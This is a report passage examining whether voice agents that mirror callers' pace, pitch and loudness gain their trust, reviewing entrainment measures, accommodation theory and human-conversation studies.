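# Voice agents that mirror how people speak, and whether it makes people trust them

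## The basic notions of vocal accommodation and trust

Vocal accommodation is when speakers change how they talk in response to the person they are talking with. The change usually makes them sound more alike, as they drift towards each other's pace, pitch and loudness. Voice agents, which are software that holds spoken conversations with users, can do the same if their makers build or train them to. Whether people then trust the agent more is an empirical question, and the answer depends a good deal on what counts as "alike" and what counts as "trust".

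For example, a customer whose flight leaves in two hours might call an airline's voice agent to get a seat on a later one. She speaks at an average of 4.6 syllables per second in the first half of the call, then speeds up to 5.4 in the second half and gets louder. The agent also speeds up, from 4.3 to 5.3, and raises its volume. It offers the same flights in the same words as it would to a caller who wasn't in a hurry. Only its prosody (the pace, pitch, loudness and rhythm of its speech) is different.

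Researchers mostly study pace, pitch and loudness. They measure pace in syllables per second and pitch as fundamental frequency, the rate at which the vocal folds open and close, in hertz (cycles per second). A typical man speaks at around 120 hertz and a typical woman at around 200. Researchers measure loudness as sound intensity in decibels, a logarithmic scale on which ten more decibels means ten times the power and sounds about twice as loud to most people. Some studies also measure voice quality, such as roughness, or timing. *Turn-Taking and Coordination in Human-Machine Interaction* (2015), for example, reports that speakers also match how long they wait before replying.

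*Measuring Prosodic Entrainment in Conversation* (Kruyt, de Jong and colleagues, 2023) lists six terms that researchers use for growing similarity between speakers, including alignment, imitation and synchrony. Speech scientists mostly say entrainment. Accommodation is broader because it also covers speakers becoming less like their partners. The term is used in communication accommodation theory, which holds that people adjust their speech to reduce or emphasise social distance. In this report, mirroring refers only to the agent adjusting its speech towards the user's. The user may well be adjusting too, since Raveh (2021), in *Vocal Accommodation in Human-Computer Interaction*, found that people shifted their pronunciation towards synthetic voices, though less than towards natural ones. So if a user and an agent sound alike by the end of a call, we can't tell from the similarity alone which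 of them adjusted.

### Proximity, convergence and synchrony

Two speakers can be alike in several ways, and the usual classification comes from Levitan and Hirschberg's *Measuring acoustic-prosodic entrainment with respect to multiple levels and dimensions*.

Speakers show proximity when they have similar values of a feature. Over the whole airline call, the customer averages 5.0 syllables per second and the agent 4.8. This gap of 0.2 means little by itself, because any two strangers may happen to talk at similar speeds. Levitan and Hirschberg therefore compared the gap between partners with the gaps between each speaker and people that speaker never talked to. If the customer differs from other agents by 0.9 on average, then 0.2 is a sign of proximity. Their recordings were of 13 Americans playing computer games in pairs, with a curtain between them. Partners were closer than strangers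 in both loudness and pace. A stricter test compared each speaker's similarity to their partner with their similarity to themselves in another session. Speakers were closer to their partner in loudness, but closer to themselves in pace.

Convergence is a gap that shrinks as the conversation goes on. In the airline call it falls from 0.3 syllables per second in the first half to 0.1 in the second, and to close it the agent had to speed up by more than the customer did. Two people who both talk at 5.0 from the first minute to the last show proximity and no convergence at all. (Accommodation theorists use "convergence" more loosely, for any shift towards the partner.)

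Synchrony means that speakers rise and fall together on a feature, however far apart they are. Suppose a different agent, with a slow voice, copies half of each change in the customer's pace:

| Exchange | Customer (syllables per second) | Agent (syllables per second) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 3.6 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 5.6 | 3.9 | 1.7 |
| 3 | 5.2 | 3.7 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 5.8 | 4.0 | 1.8 |

The two columns of speeds have a correlation of 1, but the agent never comes within 1.4 syllables per second of the customer, and the gap is wider at the end than at the start. The agent therefore shows synchrony but neither proximity nor convergence. Two speakers can also show proximity without synchrony, if they have the same average pace but one slows down whenever the other speeds up. Correlations in real conversations are much weaker than in the table. Levitan and Hirschberg found correlations between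 adjacent stretches of speech of 0.47 for average loudness, 0.28 for average pitch and only 0.15 for pace.

Comparing pitch takes an extra step because men's and women's voices differ so much in pitch. Levitan and Hirschberg converted every value into a z-score, z = (x − μ)/σ, where x is the measured value and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation for speakers of the same gender. Suppose women average 200 hertz with a standard deviation of 20, and men average 120 with a standard deviation of 12. A customer at 220 hertz and an agent with a male voice at 132 then both score 1, so their pitch counts as identical despite the 88-hertz difference. Anyone who reports that an agent "matches" its user's pitch has chosen whether and how to adjust for gender, even if they don't state it.

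The choice of method also affects the results. Kruyt and colleagues ran 12 methods on the same set of recordings, looking only at pitch, and found little agreement between them. They also cite earlier studies that looked for a common structure behind entrainment on different features and found no meaningful correlations. A finding about loudness therefore cannot be assumed to hold for pitch, and a claim that an agent entrains is incomplete without the feature, the kind of similarity and the time span.

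Disentrainment is adjustment away from the partner. If the customer speeds up from 4.6 to 5.4 syllables per second and the agent slows from 4.6 to 4.0, the agent disentrains. If the agent stays at 4.6, it is static, meaning that its prosody does not respond to the user's. The gap widens in both cases, so one again has to check who moved to tell them apart. Disentrainment can be useful. *An empirical study of the effect of acoustic-prosodic entrainment* (Gálvez, Gravano and colleagues, 2020) describes an earlier information system that lowered its volume when users shouted and talked faster when they over-articulated. Users then did both less, with a larger drop in shouting.

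### Trust and its neighbours

*An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) gives the most widely used definition of trust, "the willingness of a party to be vulnerable to the actions of another party". The truster expects the other party to do something that matters to the truster, and is willing to depend on it without being able to check or control what the other party does. The airline customer trusts the agent in this sense if she is willing to hang up before the confirmation arrives.

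This willingness rests on three perceptions. Ability is competence in a particular domain. A customer may think the agent is good at finding flights but bad at explaining visa rules. Benevolence is the belief that the trusted party wants to do the truster good, apart from any profit in it. The customer may wonder whether the agent is looking for the cheapest seat or the one that earns the airline most. Integrity is the belief that the trusted party keeps to principles the truster accepts, for instance that the airline will apply the refund rule the agent quotes. Because all three are perceptions, they can change even when the facts don't. An agent's pace of speech doesn't affect which seats it can book, but it may affect how competent or well-meaning the agent seems.

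Mayer and colleagues suggest that an employee who finds that a new supervisor has similar attitudes and preferences will credit the supervisor with more benevolence. A shared speaking pace is a much slighter similarity, and they do not show that it has the same effect. They also expect benevolence to matter more as a relationship develops, because there is little evidence of it early on. If they are right, an experiment with one short session may miss much of what mirroring does, or fails to do, over months.

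Their account concerns a party that the truster sees as acting of its own volition, which fits a colleague better than an automated phone line. Lee and See, in *Trust in automation*, widened it by treating trust as an attitude: the expectation that an agent, human or automated, will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. An attitude differs slightly from a willingness, and *Trust Us*, which compares the two definitions, links them through risk. People weigh the attitude against the risk they perceive, and the result is what they intend to do. For example, a customer might let an agent choose her seat but not rebook the flight to her own wedding, even though her opinion of the agent is the same in both cases.

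Researchers usually measure trust by questionnaire. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of measures, covers the 12-item Trust in Automation Scale and a three-item short form. Scores on both changed when experimenters varied how trustworthy a system was, as they should if the scales measure trust. But a person can report high trust in a system that doesn't deserve it. People also differ in how readily they trust before they know anything about the other party, so a comparison between a mirroring agent and a static one needs random assignment or a baseline.

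Reliance is trust shown in behaviour, such as taking an agent's advice. Lee and See argue that trust guides reliance but does not fully determine it, because time pressure, effort and self-confidence also affect it. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, note that a person may have to rely on a system they do not trust highly. The standard measure of reliance is whether people accept or reject advice. When researchers know which advice was right, they can separate over-reliance (accepting wrong advice) from under-reliance (rejecting good advice). Gálvez and colleagues used a card game in which players chose, on every turn, which of two virtual helpers to ask. Players had to ask one of them and follow the answer, so the game measured which helper they preferred, but not whether they would have relied on either if they had been free to choose neither.

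Compliance is doing what a speaker asks, whether or not one trusts the speaker. Cialdini and Goldstein (2004), in *Social Influence*, define it as going along with an explicit or implied request that the target recognises as an attempt to get a certain response. Researchers measure it by counting donations, purchases or signatures. In one experiment they review, people selling holiday cards door to door sold more when they gave the price as "three hundred pennies", then as three dollars, and then called it a bargain. The odd wording probably disrupted people's resistance, but it gave them no reason to trust the seller. Studies of automation often count following a system's recommendations as a sign of trust, and *Exploratory Models of Human-AI Teams* (2024) notes how easily such measures are confused with reliance. If the airline customer buys travel insurance just to get off the phone, she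 has complied, even though she may now trust the agent less.

Persuasion is a change in what someone believes or favours. Researchers usually measure it by asking for opinions before and after a message, or by comparing listeners with people who heard nothing. Trust can make persuasion more likely. Mayer and colleagues describe the Yale studies of the 1950s, in which a speaker's credibility depended on expertise and on having no motive to lie. But a good argument can also persuade people who distrust its source, and people who are persuaded may not act on their new belief or preference.

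Attachment is a lasting emotional bond with an agent, including reluctance to stop using it, and would not be expected to form in a single customer-service call. The idea goes back to John Bowlby's work on infants and their caregivers. *Attachment Styles and AI Chatbot Interactions Among College Students* (2026) applies three of its components to chatbots: seeking the other's company, turning to it for comfort, and using it as a secure base. (Psychologists call the first "proximity seeking", which is unrelated to proximity in speech.) Many studies add distress at separation, which Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) made their core measure in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They asked people each week how sad they felt when their conversations with an AI ended, and measured liking separately because people can keep wanting something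 they enjoy less and less. In *Understanding the Rising Human-AI Affective Bonding*, Chen, Xue and colleagues (2026) built a 20-item questionnaire from interviews with 52 emotionally engaged users, 33 of whom described bad feelings when the AI was unavailable or lost its memory of them.

### What mirroring is not

A voice agent mirrors a caller if it would have sounded different had the caller spoken differently. Raveh observed in 2021 that voice systems spoke in exactly the same manner to all users. Callers may trust a warm, clear and well-paced voice a great deal even if it doesn't adapt to them, so an experiment on mirroring needs a static agent with the same voice for comparison.

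Cloning a voice is different from mirroring how someone speaks. Cloning copies the qualities by which we recognise a person, but even a replica of the customer's own voice could speak at one fixed pace. An agent with a stock voice can mirror a caller by speeding up and slowing down with them. Speech technology can handle the two separately. *Will AI shape the way we speak?* (Székely, Miniota and Hejná, 2025) describes systems that reproduce a way of speaking from as little as ten minutes of recordings, and others that transfer speech patterns from one voice to another.

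Matching a user's words is different from matching their voice. If the customer asks to be "bumped" to the evening flight and the agent answers that it can bump her, it has matched her vocabulary, which a text chatbot could also do. Székely and colleagues note that people in conversation match both words and voice, along with sentence structure. Gálvez and colleagues point out that most earlier work on entraining dialogue systems dealt with words and syntax, or with emotion and politeness, and little of it with prosody. Results from that work are therefore weak evidence about matching pace, pitch or loudness.

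Mirroring is hardest to distinguish from responding to an emotion without copying it. Suppose a customer is angry about a missed connection, and the agent acknowledges the problem, slows down and lowers its volume. The agent is adapting closely to her, but its prosody moves away from hers, whereas an agent that mirrored her would get faster and louder. The two designs also have different technical requirements. An agent can mirror a fast, loud voice using only measurements of the sound, but an agent meant to calm angry callers has to tell whether the caller is angry or is just in a taxi with the windows open.

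## Why mirroring might build trust, and when it should backfire

Communication accommodation theory is the most developed account of why people adjust their speech to each other and how listeners react. *Speech accommodation theory*, by Giles, Mulac and colleagues, traces it to 1973, when the social psychologist Howard Giles showed that accents can converge during an interview. Linguists of the time knew that people slow down for foreigners and speak more formally to superiors, but they explained such changes mostly by social norms. In *A New Approach to the Dynamics of Speech* (1979), Giles objected that this turned the speaker into a "sociolinguistic automaton". He proposed that people also move towards a partner's way of speaking to win approval, and away from it to show disapproval or distance.

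### Convergence and the motive behind it

Giles (2016), in *Accommodative Strategies as Core of the Theory*, distinguishes two motives for converging towards a partner's way of speaking: the wish for approval and the more practical wish to be understood. Someone who talks at 100 words per minute to a partner who talks at 200 converges fully by speeding up to 200, and partially by speeding up to 150. The more speakers want approval, the more they should converge, and people with a high need for approval did match their partner's loudness and pauses more closely than others. Power also affects who converges. Salespeople in Taiwan converged towards shoppers more than shoppers did towards them. An agent that takes calls for an airline has the salesperson's role, so callers may well expect it to do most of the adjusting.

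Listeners like a speaker converging towards them only if the resulting distance between them feels right and they credit the speaker with a good motive, according to *Communication Accommodation Theory* (Gallois, Ogay and Giles, 2005).

An experiment in Montreal, which Giles describes in the 1979 essay, shows how much the second condition can matter. English-speaking Canadian students who also knew French listened to a recording of a French-speaking Canadian describing a harbour scene, which they had to draw. They first heard him learn that he could use either language. Depending on the group, he then spoke French, a mixture, fluent English with a French accent, or halting English full of pauses and mistakes. Students who heard the halting English found him the most considerate, and more of them used French when it was their turn to describe a picture. His halting English sounded like more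 of an effort, even though his fluent English was presumably closer to how the students spoke.

In a follow-up, listeners felt warmly about convergence when they attributed it to a wish to break down cultural barriers, and less so when they thought circumstances had forced it. Giles and Ogay (2007), in *Communication Accommodation Theory*, say that listeners work out a speaker's motive by considering the speaker's ability, the effort involved, and any outside pressure. An American friend of Giles's spoke no French, which French-speaking petrol station attendants in Montreal didn't mind while his car had US number plates. Once he had to switch to Quebec plates, they assumed he was an English Canadian and took his English as an insult.

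A voice agent fits this scheme badly. It speeds up without effort, and because a company built it to. A caller who thinks about this has little reason to feel flattered, though she may give the company some credit. An airline customer whose agent speeds up with her might conclude that the airline wants her to catch her flight, that it wants her off the line, or that it has found that hurried people buy more insurance from an agent who sounds hurried. The agent would sound the same in all three cases. Giles's 2016 chapter acknowledges that people sometimes converge in order to exploit their partner, and adds that listeners are slower to credit outsiders with good motives than members of their own group. If callers see an airline's software as an outsider, they would be slower to credit it with good motives too.

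The same chapter reports the theory's most direct evidence on trust, from studies of police and civilians in countries including China, Japan, Canada and the United States. Trust in the officers helped explain why people who found them more accommodating were also more compliant. But accommodation in the theory's broad sense includes explaining things simply and letting the other person speak, so the result can't be attributed specifically to prosody. People who already trust the police may also be more likely to see them as accommodating.

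### Divergence and the Welsh-accent study

The best-known study of divergence is by Richard Bourhis and Giles (1977). *Communication, context, and consequence* (Giles, Coupland and Coupland, 1991) describes it. The participants were learning Welsh, which only about 26 percent of Welsh people could speak, and they cared a good deal about the language and about being Welsh. They sat in individual booths in a language laboratory and answered a survey on language learning, which a man with a very English accent read out in English. At one point he asked why they were bothering with a "dying language with a dismal future". One woman said nothing for a while, then quietly conjugated a rude verb into the microphone. The learners' Welsh accents were broader in their replies than after a neutral question, and some of them used Welsh words.

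Bourhis and Giles picked people with a strong attachment to Welsh and then had someone insult it, so their study shows what divergence can express rather than how often it happens. Even open hostility doesn't always produce it. In a similar experiment in Belgium, a French-speaking Belgian demeaned the Flemish while speaking English to Flemish students, and at most half of them switched to Flemish in their replies. In a second experiment, he made the hostile remark in French, and nearly all of the students switched to Flemish.

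The theory also covers how listeners react. They often take divergence as rude or hostile, and the same goes for maintenance, the theory's term for keeping one's own style whatever the partner does. A static agent does exactly this, but people excuse a speaker who seems unable to adapt, so callers who assume that machines can't adapt should excuse the agent too. As they get used to agents that can adapt, they may become less forgiving and find a static one slightly rude.

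Some divergence is helpful and welcome. A speaker may slow down to get a fast talker to do the same, and therapists may say less so that their patients say more. People also don't always want a partner who behaves as they do. An interviewer, for example, probably wants a job applicant to answer questions rather than ask them all. So an agent that slows down for an angry caller could be accommodating her in the theory's psychological sense, which concerns the speaker's intentions, even though its speech diverges from hers.

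### Over-accommodation

Giles and Smith (1979) argued in *Accommodation theory* that convergence, or shifting one's speech towards the listener's, has an optimal level. According to Giles's 2016 chapter, their listeners disliked full convergence on pronunciation, speech rate and message content together, and found it patronising. They reacted better to convergence on only rate and content.

The problem may have been the total amount of convergence, in which case an agent that copies pace, pitch and loudness all at once could also overdo it. Or it may have been the pronunciation, in which case the agent may be able to copy all three safely, because they reveal much less about a person's origin and class than an accent does. Research on foreign languages gives some support to the second explanation, since native speakers often distrust learners who achieve native-like fluency and see them as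 controlling. Accent is also easy to misjudge. In one British city, West Indian immigrants picked up the local working-class accent, believing they were converging towards their white neighbours, but the neighbours were trying to lose that accent themselves and heard it as a sign of distance.

A speaker over-accommodates when they adjust more than the listener finds fitting. An agent that closes half the gap in pace has over-accommodated if the caller would have been comfortable with a quarter. Speakers can also overshoot the listener's own way of speaking, as in one study where men and women in mixed pairs adjusted their long pauses so far toward each other's that they went past them.

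Speakers often adjust to a stereotype of the listener rather than to the actual person. *Patronizing young and elderly adults* defines patronising talk as inappropriate changes based on stereotyped expectations of incompetence and dependence. In a study that Giles and colleagues cite, some nurses used baby talk with groups of elderly residents, whatever the residents' abilities. Those who could look after themselves found it demeaning, while others with much lower abilities found it caring. A voice agent that matches an elderly caller's slow speech is only mirroring her, but she may find it patronising, as those more able residents found the baby talk.

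Listeners' perceptions can also be quite different from a researcher's measurements. When people of unequal status talked, those with higher status slowed down and those with lower status sped up, so their speech moved apart. Yet both sides believed they were converging, because each was adjusting to how they expected the other to talk.

The theory is hard to test because it assumes an optimal amount of mirroring. If mirroring raises liking, a defender can say it stayed below the optimum, and if it lowers liking, that it went past it. A real test would have to set the optimum in advance, but in 1979 Giles listed the best size and rate of convergence as open questions, along with the role of awareness. Fowler, Gasiorek and Giles (2025), in *Communication accommodation theory in quantitative research*, also found that researchers had not measured the theory's main concepts consistently, and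 built a standard questionnaire to fix this.

### Rival mechanisms

Accommodation theory now covers talk with machines. *Communication Accommodation Theory* (Giles and Gardikiotis, 2025) reviews such work and cites a comparison of over- and under-accommodation in human-robot interaction, but it does not compare the theory with competing ones. Mirroring might work, or seem to, for at least five other reasons. Most of them come from research on people, so applying them to voice agents requires some inference.

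**Similarity-attraction** is the oldest explanation, and accommodation theory itself borrowed from it. The psychologist Donn Byrne found that people like others more the more attitudes they share. Similarly, a listener may notice, perhaps only vaguely, that a speaker talks as they do, and like the speaker more for it. Liking then makes it easier to believe that the speaker means well. The listener doesn't have to see a motive behind the similarity. The effect should persist even if the user notices the similarity, unless they decide it is fake, and it should grow until the two voices match. An agent that happened to speak at the caller's pace from the start should do just as well as one that adapted.

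Buller and Aune (1988), as described by Giles and colleagues, found some support for this. Both slow and fast talkers felt closer to a man who addressed them at their own speed, and were more likely to agree when he asked for volunteers. Other results don't fit this idea well. On a lower-middle-class housing estate near London, an interviewer asked women to fill in a questionnaire about inflation, speaking to half of them in a BBC accent and to the rest in a mild Cockney one. The women who heard the BBC accent wrote 49 percent more, although the Cockney accent was presumably closer to the way many of them spoke. People may therefore respond better to a prestigious accent than to one like their own.

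Causation can also run the other way. In another of Giles's experiments, 73 people heard a man with a lisp read a poem. Some were told that he was a university academic they were about to meet. They heard less of a lisp, and thought he sounded more like themselves, than those who expected no meeting. If wanting someone's approval makes them sound more similar, a correlation between trust and perceived similarity is weak evidence that mirroring builds trust.

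**The perception-behaviour link** is the idea that seeing someone do something makes us more likely to do it ourselves, without intending to. Chartrand and Bargh (1999) had people describe photographs with a partner secretly working for the experimenters. Participants shook their foot more with a partner who shook theirs, and rubbed their face more with a partner who rubbed theirs. In a second experiment, the partner copied some participants' posture and movements and sat neutrally with the others. Participants who were copied liked the partner more and thought the conversation had gone more smoothly.

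The link between perceiving a behaviour and doing it explains why people copy, but not why a voice agent does, since the agent follows a rule or its training. It does suggest that users will drift towards the agent's way of speaking. Only the second experiment, in which participants were copied, bears on trust. If being copied by a machine has the same effect, users need not attribute a motive to it, and the effect should depend on the agent adjusting as their speech changes rather than merely sounding like them. But the participants were unaware of the copying, and there is no good reason to expect the same result from people who notice it. More mirroring would then help only until it became noticeable. Chartrand and Bargh also studied movements, such as foot shaking, and their results may not extend to the pitch of a voice.

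Pickering and Garrod proposed the theory of **interactive alignment** in 2004 to explain how people come to understand each other. Hearing a word or sentence structure makes it easier to produce the same one, so two speakers begin to reuse each other's language. Alignment at one level, such as word choice, promotes alignment at others, such as sentence structure, until both speakers understand what they are talking about in the same way. For example, the airline customer and the agent both say "the early one" and both mean the 6:40 flight.

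This should affect trust mainly through perceived ability, because an agent that understands its caller seems competent. The agent needs no motive for mirroring, callers who notice it should not trust the agent less, and the benefit should level off once caller and agent understand each other. If the levels reinforce each other, mirroring any feature should help. That looks doubtful, because entrainment on one feature is a poor predictor of entrainment on another. In many agents, mirroring also wouldn't improve understanding. If the software that adjusts the agent's pace is separate from the software that works out the caller's meaning, matching her pace more closely wouldn't help the agent understand which flight she wants.

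**Ease of processing** might build trust because people tend to like things more, and believe statements more readily, when they can take them in easily. They often mistake this ease for a quality of the thing itself. Speech at a familiar pace may be easier to follow, and the listener may then find the speaker more credible. Again, no motive is needed. The effect should weaken if users realise why the speech feels easy, because they can then discount the feeling.

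If mirroring builds trust by making the agent easier to follow, it should backfire once it makes the agent harder to follow, even if the user thinks the agent means well. The easiest speech to follow may not be the user's own. A panicking caller might talk at seven syllables per second, but she would lose track of a booking reference read out at that speed. Pace should matter a lot, while pitch and loudness should make little difference as long as the agent is audible.

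Clifford Nass and colleagues argued in 1994 that people treat computers as social actors even though they know computers are machines. In one of their experiments, people rated a computer's performance more favourably when that computer asked for the rating than when another one did, as if to be polite. Their idea predicts that whatever works between people will also work with machines, and backfire in the same ways, and that users can respond to an apparent motive without believing that the machine has one. It doesn't explain why mirroring works between people.

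Dodd, Cohn and Zellou (2023), in *Comparing alignment toward American, British, and Indian English text-to-speech (TTS) voices*, had 46 Americans talk with six synthetic voices, which they presented as either devices or humans. If people adjust their speech to be understood, they should adjust more to a device, which they expect to be less competent, whereas similarity-attraction predicts more adjustment to an apparent human. Participants converged more towards the voices that seemed human. But similarity alone doesn't explain why they diverged from the American voices, which shared their dialect, and converged most towards the Indian ones, which they also liked best. An earlier study by Zellou and Cohn (2020) found that the labels had the opposite effect, with people matching vowel length more when they thought the voice was a device. People respond socially to synthetic voices, but not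 exactly as they do to each other. Both studies measured how users changed their own speech, so they provide little evidence of how users judge an agent that mirrors them.

### Predictions for a mirroring agent

| Account | Must the user attribute a motive? | Does the effect survive noticing? | What does more mirroring do? | Which features count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accommodation theory | Yes, a good one | Only if the motive seems good | Helps up to an optimum that varies by listener, then backfires | Depends on social meaning; accent is the riskiest |
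| Similarity-attraction | No | Yes, unless the similarity seems fake | Helps until the voices match | Those that seem to reveal what the speaker is like |
| Perception-behaviour link | No | Probably not | Helps until the user notices | Possibly any the user can hear and produce |
| Interactive alignment | No | Yes | Helps, then levels off | All, each reinforcing the others |
| Ease of processing | No | Less, once the user can explain the ease | Helps up to the easiest speech to follow, then backfires | Mainly pace and clarity |
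| Social rules for computers | Not consciously | As with a person | As with a person | As with a person |

Experimenters could separate several of these accounts by telling some users that the agent adapts its voice to theirs. If interactive alignment is right, this should not change the effect on trust, but if the effect depends on users being unaware, it should disappear. Under accommodation theory, the result depends on the reason users are given. The benefit should remain if they are told the agent adapts "to make it easier to follow", and reverse if they are told it adapts "to increase sales". Experimenters could also compare an agent that follows the caller's changes in pace with one that stays at the caller's average pace. If users trust both equally, the trust comes from similarity, and adapting from moment to moment adds nothing.

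## Evidence from people talking to people

Speech scientists have measured entrainment in recorded conversations since the 1970s. They mostly check whether pairs who sound more alike also get on better, take turns more smoothly or treat each other more generously. Only a few have controlled how alike two people sound and then measured how one of them responds. Designers of voice agents still draw on this work. Levitan (2014), in *Acoustic-Prosodic Entrainment in Human-Human and Human-Computer Dialogue*, inferred from it that an agent that entrains could make a better impression on users.

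### Similar speech and good relations

Michael Natale (1975) found that people who want approval match their partner's loudness more closely. Levitan's *Developing an Integrated Model of Speech Entrainment* describes the trait Natale measured, social desirability, as a "propensity to act in a social manner". The result concerns the person who does the matching, and it would hold even if none of the partners noticed the matching or liked the speaker more for it.

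Chi-Chun Lee and colleagues (2010) studied married couples in therapy as they discussed problems in their relationship. Spouses entrained more on pitch in positive conversations than in negative ones, and the amount of entrainment helped predict whether their attitudes to each other were positive. Entrainment on loudness was not related to how the conversation went. A designer relying on this study would therefore start with pitch, whereas Natale's findings favor starting with loudness.

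Levitan, Gravano and colleagues (2012), in *Acoustic-Prosodic Entrainment and Social Behavior*, tested more features and more social judgements. They used the recordings of Americans playing computer games on either side of a curtain. In the game they analysed, one player described where an object was on the screen, and the other tried to put it in the same place on their own screen. There were 12 sessions of 14 rounds each. The researchers paid people online to listen to the rounds and answer yes-or-no questions, such as whether a player was encouraging their partner or trying to be liked. Five people rated each round, so each player scored from 0 to 5 on each question.

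The more alike two players sounded, the more encouraging they seemed to the raters. When a man played with a woman, the correlation between encouragement and similarity in average loudness was 0.36, so similarity accounted for about 13 percent of the variation in the ratings (0.36² ≈ 0.13). But some pairs sounded more awkward when they were closer on jitter, an irregularity in pitch that makes a voice sound rough. Speakers who seemed to be trying to be liked also matched their partners more on some features, but the raters were less likely to prefer these speakers.

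With four judgements, eight features and three combinations of gender, there were 96 correlations to test. Sixteen were significant, and chance alone would produce about five. In the 2014 thesis, Levitan corrected for the number of tests, and only six were significant:

| Pair | Raters' judgement | Feature on which partners were similar | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man and woman | Trying to be liked | Average pitch | 0.26 |
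| Man and woman | Trying to be liked | Maximum pitch | 0.27 |
| Man and woman | Giving encouragement | Average loudness | 0.36 |
| Man and woman | Giving encouragement | Maximum loudness | 0.31 |
| Man and woman | Giving encouragement | Average pitch | 0.23 |
| Two men | Giving encouragement | Average loudness | 0.39 |

The table doesn't include pairs of women or pace. The highest correlation comes from only three sessions between men. Rounds from the same session are likely to resemble each other, so they carry less information than the same number of rounds by different people. The differences between men and women may not hold more generally. Mixed pairs entrained most in these recordings and pairs of men least, but Levitan reports that in a much larger 2019 study, neither gender nor native language, nor the two combined, explained variation in entrainment.

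Similarity was more closely linked to smooth turn-taking. Levitan and colleagues found that pairs of men who were more alike in average loudness left shorter gaps between turns, with a correlation of 0.57. For pairs of women, the highest correlation was 0.39, for pace, and mixed pairs showed no such link. These results fit theories that entrainment helps people understand each other. They are weaker evidence about trust, because two people can coordinate well on placing an object on a screen without being willing to depend on each other for anything important.

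Manson, Bryant and Gervais (2013), in *Convergence of speech rate in conversation predicts cooperation*, came closer to measuring trust by looking at what people did after talking. Groups of three strangers of the same sex talked for ten minutes. Each person then played a surprise single round of the prisoner's dilemma with each of the other two. Two players do better in this game if both cooperate than if both betray each other, but each can earn more by betraying the other. Pairs whose speech rates had converged more were more likely to cooperate, although they did not rate each other more favourably. Pairs who used words in similar ways rated each other more favourably but were no more likely to cooperate.

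If convergence in pace works by making people like each other, as similarity-attraction suggests, it should have raised the ratings too. Cooperating in the game makes a player vulnerable to the other player, and vulnerability is central to trust. But people may also cooperate because they think it is fair, regardless of what they expect the other to do.

### Liking and shared circumstances as causes

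None of these correlations shows that sounding alike makes people trust each other, because liking may come first. Schweitzer and Lewandowski, in *Convergence of Articulation Rate in Spontaneous Speech*, measured pace in 46 German conversations. By default, speakers tended to move away from their partner's pace, but whether they diverged or converged depended on how likeable the two found each other. If liking makes people converge, an agent that converged towards its users would be copying an effect of liking, which is no reason to expect users to like it more.

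The circumstances of a conversation can also make people both speak alike and feel goodwill toward each other. Researchers usually guard against this by comparing partners with people who never spoke to each other. Levitan, Beňuš and colleagues (2015), in *Entrainment and Turn-Taking in Human-Human Dialogue*, argue that this comparison works for the game recordings because every player met a stranger, played the same games and sat in a soundproof booth, so any similarity that comes from the setting should also appear between non-partners.

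That comparison removes only what all the conversations have in common. If one pair has a run of high scores, both players may get louder because they are excited, and raters may hear two people encouraging each other even though neither is adjusting to the other's voice. The link between pitch and trying to be liked may have a similar explanation. Levitan notes that both men and women raise their pitch when flirting, so the raters may have been hearing two people flirt.

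Even the link with turn-taking could exist partly because replying quickly makes partners sound more alike. In the 2015 analysis, speakers sounded slightly more like the end of their partner's last turn when they replied sooner. But the correlations were no higher than 0.07, so quick replies probably explain little of the similarity between partners.

### Experiments that control how a speaker sounds

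Researchers can establish the direction of cause by controlling how one speaker talks. In *Speech rates converge in scripted turn-taking conversations* (Schultz, O'Brien and colleagues, 2015), participants read dialogues aloud with a partner who was secretly working for the researchers and spoke either fast or slowly. The participants' pace moved towards their partner's. This shows that one person's pace affects another's, even when the words are scripted, but not whether people trust a partner whose pace moves towards their own.

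Buller and Aune's 1988 experiment is more relevant to that question. In it, a man got more volunteers when he spoke at his listeners' speed. But the experiment measured closeness and compliance rather than trust, and it tested similarity in pace rather than adaptation. An airline could try for the same effect by estimating a caller's pace from her first few sentences and then using a voice fixed at that speed.

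Experiments on verbal mimicry, in which one person repeats another's words, have measured more costly behaviour, such as tipping. In a 2003 experiment by Rick van Baaren and colleagues, a waitress in the Netherlands repeated some customers' orders word for word and acknowledged others in different words. The customers whose words she repeated left larger tips. But they may have tipped more because the repetition reassured them that she had heard their order correctly. Many voice agents already read orders and bookings back to callers without changing their prosody.

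*The Cooperation Link* cites research by Scissors, Gill and Gergle (2008) as evidence that people who mimic each other's language also trust each other more. The participants in that research communicated by typing, so prosody could not have affected the result. In Chartrand and Bargh's experiment on being copied, people had their posture and movements copied, not their speech. None of these experiments measured listeners' trust after a speaker had kept adjusting pace, pitch or loudness to them.

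### No general tendency to entrain

Most theories of entrainment imply that its forms should occur together. If people entrain because they are paying attention, want approval or are coming to understand each other, a pair who match closely in pace should tend to match in pitch and vocabulary too. Weise and Levitan (2018), in *Looking for structure in lexical and acoustic-prosodic entrainment behaviors*, tested this with 18 measures. Fifteen of them, five each for pitch, loudness and pace, included versions of proximity, convergence and synchrony. The other three covered words. They applied the measures to the game recordings and to more than 200 hours of speech from over 2,000 conversations on set topics.

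To look for structure, they first correlated every measure with every other. Among the prosodic measures in both collections, the only strong correlations, from 0.64 to 0.95, were between synchrony and similarity at turn exchanges on the same feature, two measures that overlap by definition. In the larger collection, every correlation above 0.1 was between measures of the same feature or between measures of word choice. Second, they checked whether some kinds of entrainment occurred together unusually often, and again found this only for the overlapping measures. Third, they tried to sort conversations into types. The best grouping of the game rounds scored 0.165 on a scale from −1 to 1, against 0.13 for data they had shuffled to remove any real pattern.

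Weise and Levitan's fourth method, principal component analysis, combines measures to capture as much of the variation as possible in a few combinations. If a general tendency to entrain lay behind all 18 measures, one or two combinations should capture most of the variation. For the larger collection, they needed 13 combinations to capture 90 percent, and the first three captured only 31 percent. Three combinations of 18 unrelated measures would capture about 17 percent. Most of the difference between 31 and 17 percent comes from measures that partly duplicate each other.

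Rahimi and colleagues (2017) did report correlations between entrainment on words and on prosody in group conversations, although they corrected less strictly for the number of tests. Weise and Levitan also allow that emotional tone or linguistic style might show more structure than pitch or pace. But a strong general tendency would probably have shown up in over 2,000 conversations.

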